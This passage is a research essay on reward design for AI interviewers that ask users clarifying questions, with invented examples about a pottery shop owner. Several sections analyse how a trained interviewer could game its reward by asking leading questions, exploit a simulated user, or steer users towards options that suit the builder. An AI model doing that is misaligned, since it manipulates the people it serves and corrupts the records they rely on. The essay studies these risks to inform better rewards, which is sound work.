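The researchers preregistered their study, recording their plan before collecting data. The analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image generator to recreate it. The interviewer then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, until the participant chose to stop, and the generator made one image at the end. Each participant did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for close matches but eventually paid it to everyone.

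The researchers compared each participant's first request and the interviewer's final description with a full description of the photograph. They also compared the images generated from both texts with the photograph itself. Another model scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The last two rows of the table show how much that score improved from the first request to the final result.

| Average per round | Untrained interviewer | Trained interviewer |
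|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Improvement in the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer matches. The improvement roughly doubled on both measures but was still small on a scale that goes up to 1. Nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the results, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't establish that people were more satisfied.

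The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. It was not statistically significant when they answered no questions or only one, which fits the idea that the benefit comes from the conversation.

Each exchange took more work with the trained interviewer, because its questions were about 21 words longer on average and people's answers about 17 words longer. Rounds with the same number of questions took about as long as with the untrained model, so people saved time by stopping earlier. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. But longer questions are also more tiring, and some people may have stopped for that reason. The researchers say the figures don't show a reduction in mental effort.

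They then had a language model summarise how the questions differed. The trained interviewer asked fewer yes/no questions and more that began with "what". The untrained interviewer asked, for example, "Is the statue meant to represent a Roman or Greek figure", while a typical question from the trained interviewer was which specific elements the scene should include. People answering the trained interviewer hedged less. One wrote of "two dark brick chimneys rising from the roof", while someone answering the untrained interviewer wrote "Im not sure but maybe the left".

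This is the study's closest evidence on leading questions. Like Pew's list of election issues, the question about the statue leaves out possible answers. It offers only two, while the trained interviewer's question leaves the answer to the person. But the summaries don't include how often each kind of question appeared, and a yes/no question isn't necessarily leading.

The change may have more to do with efficiency than fairness, since less suggestive questions happen to collect more facts in this task. A yes/no question about one guess tends to recover at most one fact. The researchers audited 667 of the simulated user's answers to the trained interviewer and found that 31% revealed two or more hidden facts, although the user was instructed to give one at a time. The interviewer had asked for 81% of the revealed facts only by topic, for instance by asking about the background without suggesting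 what was in it.

### A user who can't be misled

Pranav M R and colleagues did the audit to check whether the interviewer had found a way to exploit the simulated user. The user had volunteered only 1% of the hidden facts it revealed, so the researchers concluded that the interviewer had earned most of its reward by asking questions. The audit used the same language model that played the user, so it could have missed problems that stemmed from that model's own flaws. It also did not examine whether loaded wording changed any answers.

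The user's rules make it unlikely that a leading question will get a wrong answer. If the interviewer asks, "Since the sky is cloudy, should the light be soft?", a user following the rules will look at the description and reply that the sky is blue. The interviewer then learns a hidden fact even though its question assumed something false. Leading questions could waste a turn in this training, but they couldn't produce the wrong answers that make them harmful, so the reward had little opportunity to teach the interviewer to avoid them.

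The real participants were hard to mislead too, because the photograph stayed on the screen. Someone looking at a horse and buggy won't be persuaded that the sign shows a car. The pottery owner has nothing similar to consult about refunds. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that real users may have uncertain or changing preferences, or may want the assistant to make some decisions for them. They add that people left out important details even with the photograph in view, so a good question can help even someone whose wishes are completely settled.

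The reward also doesn't penalise unwanted additions, and neither does the alignment score that Zhou and colleagues used. This weakness would remain even if the simulated user were easier to lead. A misleading answer lowers the reward only when it displaces something the person wanted, so an interviewer that persuades the pottery owner to add two unwanted payment services loses no reward as long as card and cash are also on the list.

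A November 2026 study by a separate team corrects this. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from real requests to a commercial assistant and used F1 to judge the final answer. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's details that the user wanted, with recall, the share of the wanted details that the answer contains:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

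If the owner wants card and cash, and the document lists those two and two others, recall is 1 but precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67. A reward based on recall alone would be 1.

This team also scored each question separately, based on the details it recovers immediately and how well the conversations that follow tend to end. This addresses the problem of good and bad questions sharing one reward at the end of an interview. The trained model drew out missing information for more than 88% of vague requests, whereas seven existing models had asked a follow-up question for fewer than 11%. It did not ask needless questions when a request was already complete.

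The training questions are a reason for caution because the stronger model that wrote the candidates could see the details the user had left out. It might have written "Do you want five bullet points?" because it knew the answer was yes. The simulated user reveals a detail whenever a question matches it, so a question that contains the right answer can get as much reward as a neutral one. After training, the interviewer no longer gets the right answer from the stronger model, so the same style of question would suggest the interviewer's own guess. The researchers don't report whether this happened.

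### Knowing when to stop

An interviewer rewarded for recovered intent should also learn to keep going while important subjects remain. In another test, Pranav M R and colleagues let the interviewer decide when to stop and allowed up to two questions per hidden fact. With a patient user, the version trained with patient users asked about two questions fewer than there were hidden facts, and the version trained with impatient users asked almost five fewer. Across all the tests where the interviewer decided when to stop, the trained versions recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the researchers fixed the number of questions.

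An interviewer that stops early may never reach the subjects that its user hasn't thought of, such as broken pots. The result doesn't show that the reward encourages stopping early, because the number of questions was fixed during training and the model had no chance to learn when to stop. The trained model still did better than the untrained one, which rarely asked anything when it had the choice. But a developer who wants an interviewer to decide well when to stop will have to include that decision in its training.

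Pranav M R and colleagues argue that an assistant also influences users when it fails to ask. An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants must rely on its own assumptions, which can include stereotypes. They cite an earlier study in which nudges, or small cues in how options are presented, strongly swayed many language models when products had matching ratings and prices. Giving the models an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect. The pottery owner may therefore be better off with a slightly leading question about payment than with an assistant that chooses card without asking, since the question at least gives the owner a chance to object.

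The October study is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning inevitably makes an interviewer's questions more leading. After more than 200 rounds of updates, the interviewer seemed to ask fewer suggestive questions, and real people got closer to a target that the researchers could check. But the study involved only one small model and one task, and compared the trained model only with its untrained version. It also needed a complete description of what each user wanted, which nobody has for the pottery owner.

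Researchers could test the argument about leading questions by changing one rule for the simulated user. It would sometimes accept the interviewer's suggestion, even when it contradicted the description, instead of always answering truthfully. If the optimistic view is right, an interviewer trained with this more suggestible user should make fewer suggestions as training goes on. As of December 2026, no known study has included this experiment, although the existing training set-up would need no new data from people.

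## The case that many preferences are formed by the questions

The pottery shop owner knows that the neighbours pay in cash, but may never have thought about who should bear the cost when a pot arrives broken. If so, the owner has no policy for an interviewer to find and will form one only when prompted, which in an AI interview happens when the question is asked.

In the first two views, the standard for a question is how far it moves the answer away from what the person already wanted. The third view is that this standard fails when the person wanted nothing in particular. Measuring recovered intent has the same problem, because a researcher has to invent a hidden wish about refunds for the interviewer to recover.

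The interviewer can't avoid influencing the owner either. If it never mentions refunds, the owner gets whatever the coding agent assumes. An open question leaves a tired owner to improvise, and a list of policies favours the ones on it. An experienced web designer would explain what other small shops do and what each policy tends to cost, and few owners would call that manipulation. On this view, some guidance is part of the help, and developers should work out which kinds are acceptable. The argument doesn't apply to cash, because there the owner already has a settled wish that a bad question can distort.

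### Where answers come from

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be replying at random, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on training language models with human ratings. Converse called such replies non-attitudes. People who have no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, as some did when pollsters in Cincinnati asked about a law that didn't exist. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with steady views look just as changeable. If he was right, some of these people did have opinions that clearer questions would have revealed.

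John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold many considerations about an issue that point in different directions, and that they answer questions by averaging the ones that come to mind at that moment.

Suppose the pottery owner has ten considerations about refunding broken pots, six in favour and four against. Three come to mind at random, and the majority decides the answer. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 80 contain at least two in favour, so the owner says yes 67% of the time. If the question mentions careless couriers, a consideration in favour, that one is certain to be among the three, and the chance of a yes rises to 83%. If it instead mentions the cost of replacing a pot, a consideration against, the chance falls to 42%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one version of a question could be twice as likely to get a yes as another, even though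 each mentions only something the owner already believed.

In the model, six of the owner's ten considerations favour refunds, so the owner would say yes every time if all ten came to mind. This suggests that an interviewer can help by bringing up more considerations from both sides, but would be leading the owner by bringing up only one side.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in 1971, when they asked people to choose between gambles and to price them. Suppose one ticket offers an eight-in-nine chance of winning $4 and another offers a one-in-nine chance of winning $40. On average, the first pays $3.56 and the second $4.44. With pairs like this, people often choose the ticket that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. Someone might choose the first ticket, for example, but ask $3.50 to sell it and $6 to sell the second.

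The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning it. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, instead of consulting a complete, existing ranking. Asking more carefully wouldn't settle which ticket the person "really" prefers, because choosing and pricing are both reasonable ways to find out.

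These theories call for different behaviour from an interviewer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a non-attitude carries no information about what a person values, whereas a constructed preference carries some. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and training a model on it can be defensible. The owner's lean towards refunds is a weak preference of this kind. The owner probably has no view on server-side rendering, so the interviewer would do better to make that decision itself and say so than to record a preference.

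### Fixed wording or conversation

Survey researchers have argued for decades about how much help an interviewer should give. In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and responds to confusion with a neutral prompt, such as repeating the question. In a conversational interview, the interviewer may then say whatever will help the person understand the question as its designers intended. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives the example of someone who babysits for several families and doesn't know whether that is more than one job. A conversational interviewer can explain that the survey counts it as one, while a strictly standardised interviewer has to leave the babysitter to decide.

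Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared the two methods in an experiment published in 1997. *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes 43 telephone interviews that used twelve questions from American government surveys. People answered about invented situations, shown in floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half of the situations fitted the questions easily. In the other half, the answer depended on an official definition, such as the one that determines whether a room with only one bathroom fixture counts as a half bathroom.

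| | Standardised | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, straightforward situations | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated situations | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview, in minutes | 3.41 | 11.47 |

Conversational interviewing made almost no difference to accuracy in the easy cases and tripled it in the hard ones, but the interviews took more than three times as long. Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* also reports on techniques that gave interviewers some freedom to explain, but less than in the conversational interviews. Across all five techniques, each extra minute of interviewing was associated with a gain in accuracy of about 7%.

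The researchers had deliberately made half of the laboratory situations complicated, and ordinary life might be simpler. They therefore interviewed 227 Americans twice about their own homes and purchases, using the standardised method the first time. In the second interview, 11% of answers changed if the method was standardised again and 22% if it was conversational. In the standardised interviews, 57% of the purchases people listed fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in the conversational ones. One woman first said that five people lived in her home, then changed this to four when the second interviewer explained that the survey left out people away at college, as her sister was.

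Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, who argued for standardised interviewing in 1990, objected that conversational interviewers are free to lead or mislead people. Supporters of standardisation would rather test questions in advance and rewrite the confusing ones, so that everyone hears the same words and no interviewer has to improvise. They also worry that answers won't be comparable if only some people hear a definition, because not everyone will have answered the same question.

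In the 1997 experiment, the conversational interviewers rarely gave misleading explanations. They gave explicit guidance on about two thirds of the questions. In 7% of those cases some of the information was wrong, and in 3% the person also gave a wrong answer. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested the wider concern that interviewers each lead people in their own way, using a national face-to-face survey, in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* If interviewers do this, answers collected by the same interviewer should resemble each other more than they otherwise would. Conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially increasing this resemblance.

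That result is less reassuring when the interviewer is an AI. Comparing interviewers can reveal a slant only if some of them lack it, and one trained model may bring the same slant to a million interviews. It could meet the standardisers' demand for consistency while leading every respondent in the same direction.

The accuracy figures also depend on there being a right answer. The survey's designers decided that the sister at college doesn't count as living at home, but nobody has an official definition of the refund policy this shop owner wants. The experiments are good evidence that an interviewer should explain what a question means, but not that it should recommend an answer.

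They do suggest giving the explanation without waiting for a request. In the subsample of field interviews analysed for this, people had asked for only 4% of the help they received. An owner who thinks "refund" covers store credit may not know there is anything to ask about.

### An assistant trained to help people discover what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in a training method called DiscoverLLM. They start from research on design and writing, which found that people often learn what they want by looking at possible results. In their example, a user wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which. Only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant does the user realise that they want something restrained but personally revealing. Asking "What type of unique tone do you want?" at the start would not have helped.

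The simulated user in this method has a tree of wishes that run from general to specific. For a poem, "includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". At first the user knows only some of the general wishes and can't express the others. A wish becomes known when the assistant asks about it directly or produces something that satisfies it. Near misses also help, so several poems about dogs can bring the user closer to realising that they want a cat.

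The assistant earns one point for each newly discovered wish and loses up to one point for a long reply:

reward = newly discovered wishes − min(0.001 × excess length, 1)

Excess length is the number of tokens (word fragments) above a limit, which was 250 for most of training. At that limit, a 750-token reply that uncovers two wishes scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models this way. In simulated creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B uncovered 45.2% of the wishes that separated one model from another, compared with 39.0% for the original model instructed to help users explore. But the trained versions of Llama did no better than the original at technical writing.

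The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with help from one of three randomly assigned assistants. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM model, 84% rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original Qwen model and 72% for the original with instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between the highest and lowest figures is about three people, which could easily be chance.

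Some participants said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". They may already have had a vague wish for what the model suggested, but people who had just adopted its suggestion might say the same. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish the two cases.

The simulation can't distinguish them either, because the tree is fixed before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have no direction, which would give an assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. Their simulated user accepts only what it was already disposed to like and never abandons a wish it has discovered. The reward also favours specific suggestions. "What type of pet?" earns no points if the user can't answer yet, while a poem about a cat earns a point if the tree contains a cat. By the strict test in *SparkMe*, a question that introduces the cat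 is leading.

A specific suggestion may be the kindest way to help a person who can't answer the open question. But this training includes no users who would have been equally happy with a dog and take the cat because it was suggested first. An owner choosing a refund policy could easily be equally happy with several options and take the first one suggested.

### Changing only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wording of a question changes how people express a preference when their goal stays the same. They taught people a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short paths. One path might collect more points straight away, while the other made better progress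 towards the destination.

Nine people answered each version of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", a second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving answers towards the path with more points so far. The wording about decision-making moved answers slightly towards the better-chosen path, but not significantly.

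In a follow-up with ten people per version, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither of the two new effects they aimed for was significant. They had written the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle would end up, but it significantly moved answers towards the path with better decisions. So even though the researchers had chosen their words carefully, they didn't foresee one question's main effect.

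These results fit Slovic's account, since people who knew exactly what earned points still compared the paths differently depending on the question. They don't show that a question can give someone a new goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the goal fixed because they wanted to change only how people expressed it, so that a learning algorithm would interpret their answers correctly. In the first game, an algorithm trained on answers to the reworded questions more often learned to play well. This influence helped the system interpret people's answers, and proponents of the third view could reasonably cite it as acceptable.

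Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in ratings that developers use for training. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user types "Hello" and the AI offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers also checked whether people gave similar harmfulness ratings to requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Across three pairs of such requests, about 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, but about 17% were more than 30 points apart.

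The paper also reports its own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. About 13% of participants, or two people, shifted by at least 15 points on either pair. That is hard to reconcile with the average, unless those two shifted by a very large amount or nearly everyone else shifted by just under 15 points in the same direction.

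The survey provides very little evidence about leading questions. It used only two pairs of requests, so the result may depend on those examples. In one pair, the first version asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps and omits those words. A rater could reasonably consider the second more harmful. The participants were also judging other people's requests, so their answers aren't direct evidence of how an owner decides what to want.

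### Would the person keep the answer?

If there is no earlier answer to compare with, developers could look at what happens to the new answer afterwards. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. These signs suggest some ways to tell helpful questions from leading ones.

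One test is to show the person the alternatives and ask whether they would still give the same answer. An owner who ticked "card (recommended)" might see a full list of payment methods, remember the neighbours and add cash. The first answer would then have depended on what the question left out. An owner who chose to replace broken pots might look at refunds, store credit and insurance, each with its costs and benefits, and still prefer replacement. The interviewer's question led to that preference, but the owner has now compared it with the other possibilities. The test's weakness is that somebody has to write the descriptions of the alternatives, and those descriptions can be leading too.

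Asking again after a delay addresses a different problem, which is that an answer may not last. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the considerations that a question brings to mind should fade, so an answer based on one remark about couriers may change within a week. But an answer may also last only because people remember what they said and want to be consistent, or because the site is already half built. And a changed answer doesn't prove that the first question was leading, because the owner may have learned something from a week of broken parcels.

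The developer could also tell the person how the interviewer chose the question, then see whether they keep their answer. Suppose the interviewer labeled card payment "recommended" because most customers of similar shops pay that way. The owner would probably be glad to know this and might keep the answer. But suppose instead that training made the label more common because owners who saw it were less likely to reply "don't care". Many owners would want to reconsider, even if card payment turned out to suit them. This test covers the reason for the influence, which the tests using alternatives and a delay do not. It works only if the explanation is true and the person can understand it.

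Passing all these tests would not prove that the interviewer had understood the person. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent while answering a different question from the one intended. Similarly, the owner who takes "refund" to include store credit would give the same answer next week. Conversation is a better remedy for such misunderstandings.

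A more serious objection is that a skilled interviewer could lead someone to an answer that they keep endorsing. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the system converts Bob to conspiracy theories. He might keep his new view after a month, with the alternatives in front of him, and even after learning why the system had shown him the theories. The word "smashed" still affected the answers of Loftus and Palmer's students a week later, so a delay doesn't reliably remove a question's influence. If developers rewarded interviewers for answers that passed these tests, training would favour whatever made people stick to their answers, including persuasive reasons they could repeat to themselves later.

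Comparing groups would expose some of this. Suppose one interviewer steers half of a large group of shop owners towards refunds, and another steers the rest towards replacements. If nearly all the owners in each half still endorse their own policy a week later, we can conclude only that the steering worked, not which policy suits which shop.

A defender of the third view could accept that result and deny that it harmed anyone. Both policies may be good, and people often form lasting preferences under the influence of teachers and friends. This is a fair reply about any single owner. It is less convincing if the interviewer steers every owner towards refunds because replacements are harder to build. Each owner might then be content with a policy that suits the builder more than the shops.

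Telling owners the reason would help most in that case, but a trained policy may not contain a reason to pass on. If a wording became common because it scored well in training, the honest explanation is that it scored well. Whether an owner should accept that explanation depends on what the score measured.

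## Which rewards pay for a leading question

The first disagreement between the pessimistic and optimistic views is over whether a leading question earns more reward than a neutral one. This depends on the reward formula, as an invented example shows.

### One question put to 100 owners

Suppose an AI interviewer asks 100 shop owners what should happen when a pot arrives broken. Forty want to give a refund, 20 want to send a replacement, and 40 have no view. The neutral question offers "refund", "replacement" and "don't care", and everyone answers truthfully. The leading question marks "refund" as recommended, which persuades 30 of the 40 owners with no view and 10 of the 20 who want replacements to choose it.

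| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | 40 | 80 |
| "Replacement" | 20 | 10 |
| "Don't care" | 40 | 10 |
| Records that don't match the owner's view | 0 | 40 |
| Minus the share of "don't care" replies | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy among the 60 owners with a view | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Zhou and colleagues used the negative of the share of "DontCare" replies as their user reward. The leading question scores 0.30 higher on that measure, although 40 of its 100 records are false. The requirements document would list a wish that the 30 owners with no view didn't have when the interviewer asked, even if they might later come to like refunds.

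Suppose the developer also rewards accuracy among the 60 owners with a view, multiplied by a weight *w*:

total reward = −(share of "don't care" replies) + *w* × accuracy

The reward is now −0.40 + *w* for the neutral question and −0.10 + 0.83*w* for the leading one. The leading question scores 0.30 higher on the first part and a sixth of *w* lower on the second, so the neutral question has the higher total only when *w* is above 1.8. A developer who weighted the two parts equally would still train the interviewer to recommend refunds.

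The threshold depends heavily on how many owners abandon a view they already held. If all 20 who want replacements switch to refunds, it falls to 0.9. If only two switch, it rises to 9. If none do, no weight is large enough, because the recommendation still turns 30 non-answers into answers while accuracy stays at 1.00. With this reward, a gentle suggestion that sways only the undecided is harder to train away than a forceful one.

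The accuracy score doesn't penalize most of the false records because it leaves out owners with no view. If the developer counts "no preference" as the correct record for those owners, the leading question's accuracy falls to 0.60 and the threshold falls to 0.75. Even when nobody with a view switches, the leading question's accuracy is only 0.70, and the neutral question earns a higher reward at any weight above 1.

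### When nobody follows the recommendation

Now suppose that owners ignore every recommendation. All 100 have a favourite colour for the website's header, so a question about colour earns 0, while the question about broken pots still earns −0.40. Training will favour the colour question even though it is not a leading question.

This keeps the interview focused if the 40 owners really don't mind what happens to broken pots, but it avoids a hard question if they only need a minute to think. Either way, the interviewer may never hear from the 60 owners who had a view on breakages.

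The closest measurement of this problem comes from software repair. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about bug reports with some details removed. A coding agent then tried to fix each bug using the answers. Part of CLARITI's reward was for answerability, the share of its questions that could be answered from the full report.

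A model can score well on answerability without learning anything useful. If the report already says that the build failed with exit code 1, the model can ask for the exit code. It can also ask which software versions the user has, which suits almost any bug. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore scored each set of questions in four stages, checking whether the report already contained the answers, whether the questions were generic, whether the user could answer them, and whether they sought the kind of information that helps an agent fix bugs. A set that failed one stage earned nothing and didn't reach the next.

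With all four stages, the agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs, compared with 22.4% when nobody asked questions. Without the relevance stage, answerability rose slightly, from 0.373 to 0.390, but the agent fixed only 32.0% of the bugs. The model's questions had become slightly easier for users to answer but less relevant to fixing the bugs. The difference between 36.8% and 32.0% is only 12 bugs, so another training run might narrow it.

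Leaving out the answerability stage did more damage. The agent then fixed 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than when it asked no questions. Questions that users can't answer are nearly useless, so rewarding easy questions isn't a mistake in itself, but the reward also needs a separate measure of importance, which is harder to obtain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated importance from 700 attempts to fix bugs with different details missing, and called the resulting ranking only an indicative trend. Nobody has similar data on how much worse a shop's website is when the interviewer doesn't ask about breakages.

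### How other rewards compare

Several research teams have trained AI interviewers with other rewards. None of them counted leading questions, but their reward formulas give some indication of whether a question that suggests an answer could receive a higher reward than a neutral one.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose reward depends partly on how much effort its questions require from the user. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy. It loses 0.1 for each question the user answers with "I don't know" and 0.5 for each question that would require the user to look something up. It is also rewarded for completing the task and for following the user's preferences about how it asks.

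With a real user, a recommendation that turned "I don't know" into a guess would spare the agent a 0.1 penalty. In training it probably wouldn't, because the simulated user checks whether the full request contains the answer. A false answer could also make the agent fail the task. However, one type of simulated user answers only multiple-choice questions, and another answers only simple questions. Training therefore encourages a format that makes it easy to recommend an option, even if it doesn't reward the recommendation.

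In a follow-up study, 33 people with programming experience tried the trained agent and two others on 100 tasks each. They judged that the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions. But it asked them more high-effort questions than the other two, partly because the simulation inaccurately modeled what people find hard. The participants could see the full problem and a correct solution, so the study is weak evidence of how easily the agent could have led them.

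*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an interviewer to question people before a research agent compiles a long report. The main part of the reward measures how closely the question's wording resembles a hidden list of the user's wishes, regardless of how the user replies. If the user wants an analysis of multi-factor trading strategies, a question that names those strategies will probably score higher than "Which strategies interest you?" A question that wrongly guesses "single-factor strategies" might score nearly as well, because most of the words are the same.

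Luo and colleagues measured how well the questions matched the hidden wishes and how good the final reports were, but did not test whether the questions were leading. Their reward also penalises repeated and irrelevant questions. Without those penalties, the two matching scores fell from 36.4% to 12.7% and from 27.5% to 15.8%. The penalties wouldn't discourage a suggestion that was new and relevant.

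Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, base part of the reward on what the user's reply adds. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

information gain = log P(correct answer | question and reply) − log P(correct answer | question alone)

The question appears in both terms, so the interviewer gets no reward just for putting the correct answer in it. Suppose a user wants a company's 2019 tax figure but doesn't give the year, and the accounts list figures for 2018 and 2019. After the interviewer asks "Which year?", the model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.5, and the user's reply raises it to 0.9. The gain is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.59 in natural logarithms. Asking "You mean 2019, right?" raises the probability to 0.8 before the user replies, so a reply that brings it to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

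A wrong suggestion can produce a larger gain than the neutral question. "You mean 2018, right?" might lower the starting probability to 0.2, and a correction from the user that raised it to 0.9 would then be a gain of 1.50. An interviewer that guessed the year correctly half the time would average 0.81 if users corrected every wrong guess, more than it would get from the neutral question. If a user accepts the wrong year, the gain falls to its minimum of −0.5, so the neutral question does better once more than about 22% of users who are given a wrong year accept it.

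These probabilities are invented, but the simulated user in the study has access to the true intent and cooperates, so it would probably correct every wrong guess. A reward that looks resistant to suggestion could therefore favour leading questions in training. Real users who were less willing to correct the interviewer would then end up with false records.

Li, Wu and Meng measured the accuracy of the final answers and how often the model asked about ambiguous and clear requests. On a test about company accounts, leaving information gain out of the reward lowered accuracy from 0.768 to 0.700 for answers that followed a question. Removing a separate bonus for asking about ambiguous requests roughly doubled the share of failed questions. In many of the failures, the model answered its own question or merely restated the request.

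Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, charge the assistant for each question and for each word of its final answer:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

The simulated user has one reading of an ambiguous query in mind. Asking a question carries a penalty of α, so the assistant does best to ask only when the question is expected to raise accuracy by more than α. The penalty is the same whatever the user replies, so suggesting an answer can't reduce it, and a suggestion that led to the wrong reading would lower accuracy.

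The assistant can see both penalties, and after training it asked fewer questions when the penalty for questions was higher. On ambiguous general-knowledge queries, it asked questions in 40% of conversations, compared with 67% for the same model with only written instructions. It also scored higher on accuracy, 19.9 out of 100 compared with 16.2. But every simulated user had a definite meaning in mind, so the training included nobody like the 40 owners with no view.

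In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) trained models to ask clarifying questions about photographs. One query is whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which depends on where it was taken. A clarifying question earns 0.5 if the reply changes the model's final answer, even if the new answer is wrong, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. The leading question "This is Australia, isn't it?" could therefore earn 0.5 if it prompted a false "yes" that changed the answer. Other parts of the reward discourage such questions by favouring ones that use words such as "what" and "which" or resemble questions that people have approved.

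| Reward | Could a suggestion raise it? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Not directly, because it ignores the reply | Bugs fixed, answerability, relevance and number of questions |
| Effort penalties (Sun and colleagues) | Yes, if it replaces "I don't know" with a guess | Task success, user effort, adherence to preferences and user ratings |
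| Similarity to hidden wishes (Luo and colleagues) | Yes, by naming a likely answer | Matches with hidden wishes and report quality |
| Information gain (Li, Wu and Meng) | Yes, if users reliably correct wrong guesses | Answer accuracy and when the model asked |
| Price per question (Berant and colleagues) | Not by avoiding a non-answer | Accuracy, reward, answer length and how often the model asked |
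| Changed answer (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, even if the new answer is wrong | Answer accuracy and question quality |

### Repairing the reward

The simplest fix is to stop penalising "don't care". In the example, the neutral and leading questions would then score the same on the first part of the reward, and any positive weight on accuracy would give the neutral question the higher total. This assumes either that the leading question changes some answers from owners who have a view, or that the developer counts "no preference" as a correct record.

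Without effort penalties, the interviewer has less reason to avoid pointless questions. In preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues, an agent trained without effort penalties or bonuses asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. An agent trained with the penalties asked 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also about 70% of the good ones. Adding the small bonus for easy questions brought back only some of the good questions, for an average of 1.02 out of 1.10.

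A fixed penalty per question, as in the work of Berant and colleagues, is a better compromise. It discourages pointless questions without making "don't care" worse than any other reply, so the interviewer doesn't reduce its penalty by talking people out of that answer. But the developer has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too large, the interviewer will guess what the owner wants instead of asking. The penalty is also the same whether the owner quickly taps a colour or spends five minutes thinking about breakages.

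Another fix is to score the result against the user's hidden intent, as in the training to recover details of photographs. The answer key has to mark where the user has no preference, or the refunds that the 30 undecided owners accept won't count as errors. Scoring the finished product can also take too much computing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided against using the number of bugs fixed as a training reward because the coding agent might need 30 steps to test each set of questions.

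*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) describes a reward based on a checklist of missing items that only the judge scoring the model can see. A question earns 0.8 if it covers some of the items and 1.0 if it covers them all. The model loses 0.8 for a question that covers none and 2.0 for answering too soon. If breakages are on the list, an interviewer that asks only about colours can't earn full marks. But this part of the reward depends on which items the model asks about, so a leading question about breakages scores as well as a neutral one. The extra 0.2 for covering every item may also encourage the model to put everything into one long question, which is harder to answer.

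*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards the model for the quality of its questions only when its final answer is correct. An interviewer trained this way would earn no reward for a well-phrased recommendation that sent an owner to the wrong policy. It would also earn no reward for excellent questions if the final answer was wrong for some other reason, so it would learn less from difficult tasks.

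A developer could also target the recommendation by giving less reward when a user accepts a marked default. With the "don't care" penalty, an accepted default scores 0, which is already the maximum, so the developer would have to penalize it. If the penalty were the same as for a "don't care", the leading question in the example would score −0.90, well below the neutral question's −0.40. A penalty of just over 0.375 for each accepted default would be enough to make the neutral question score higher.

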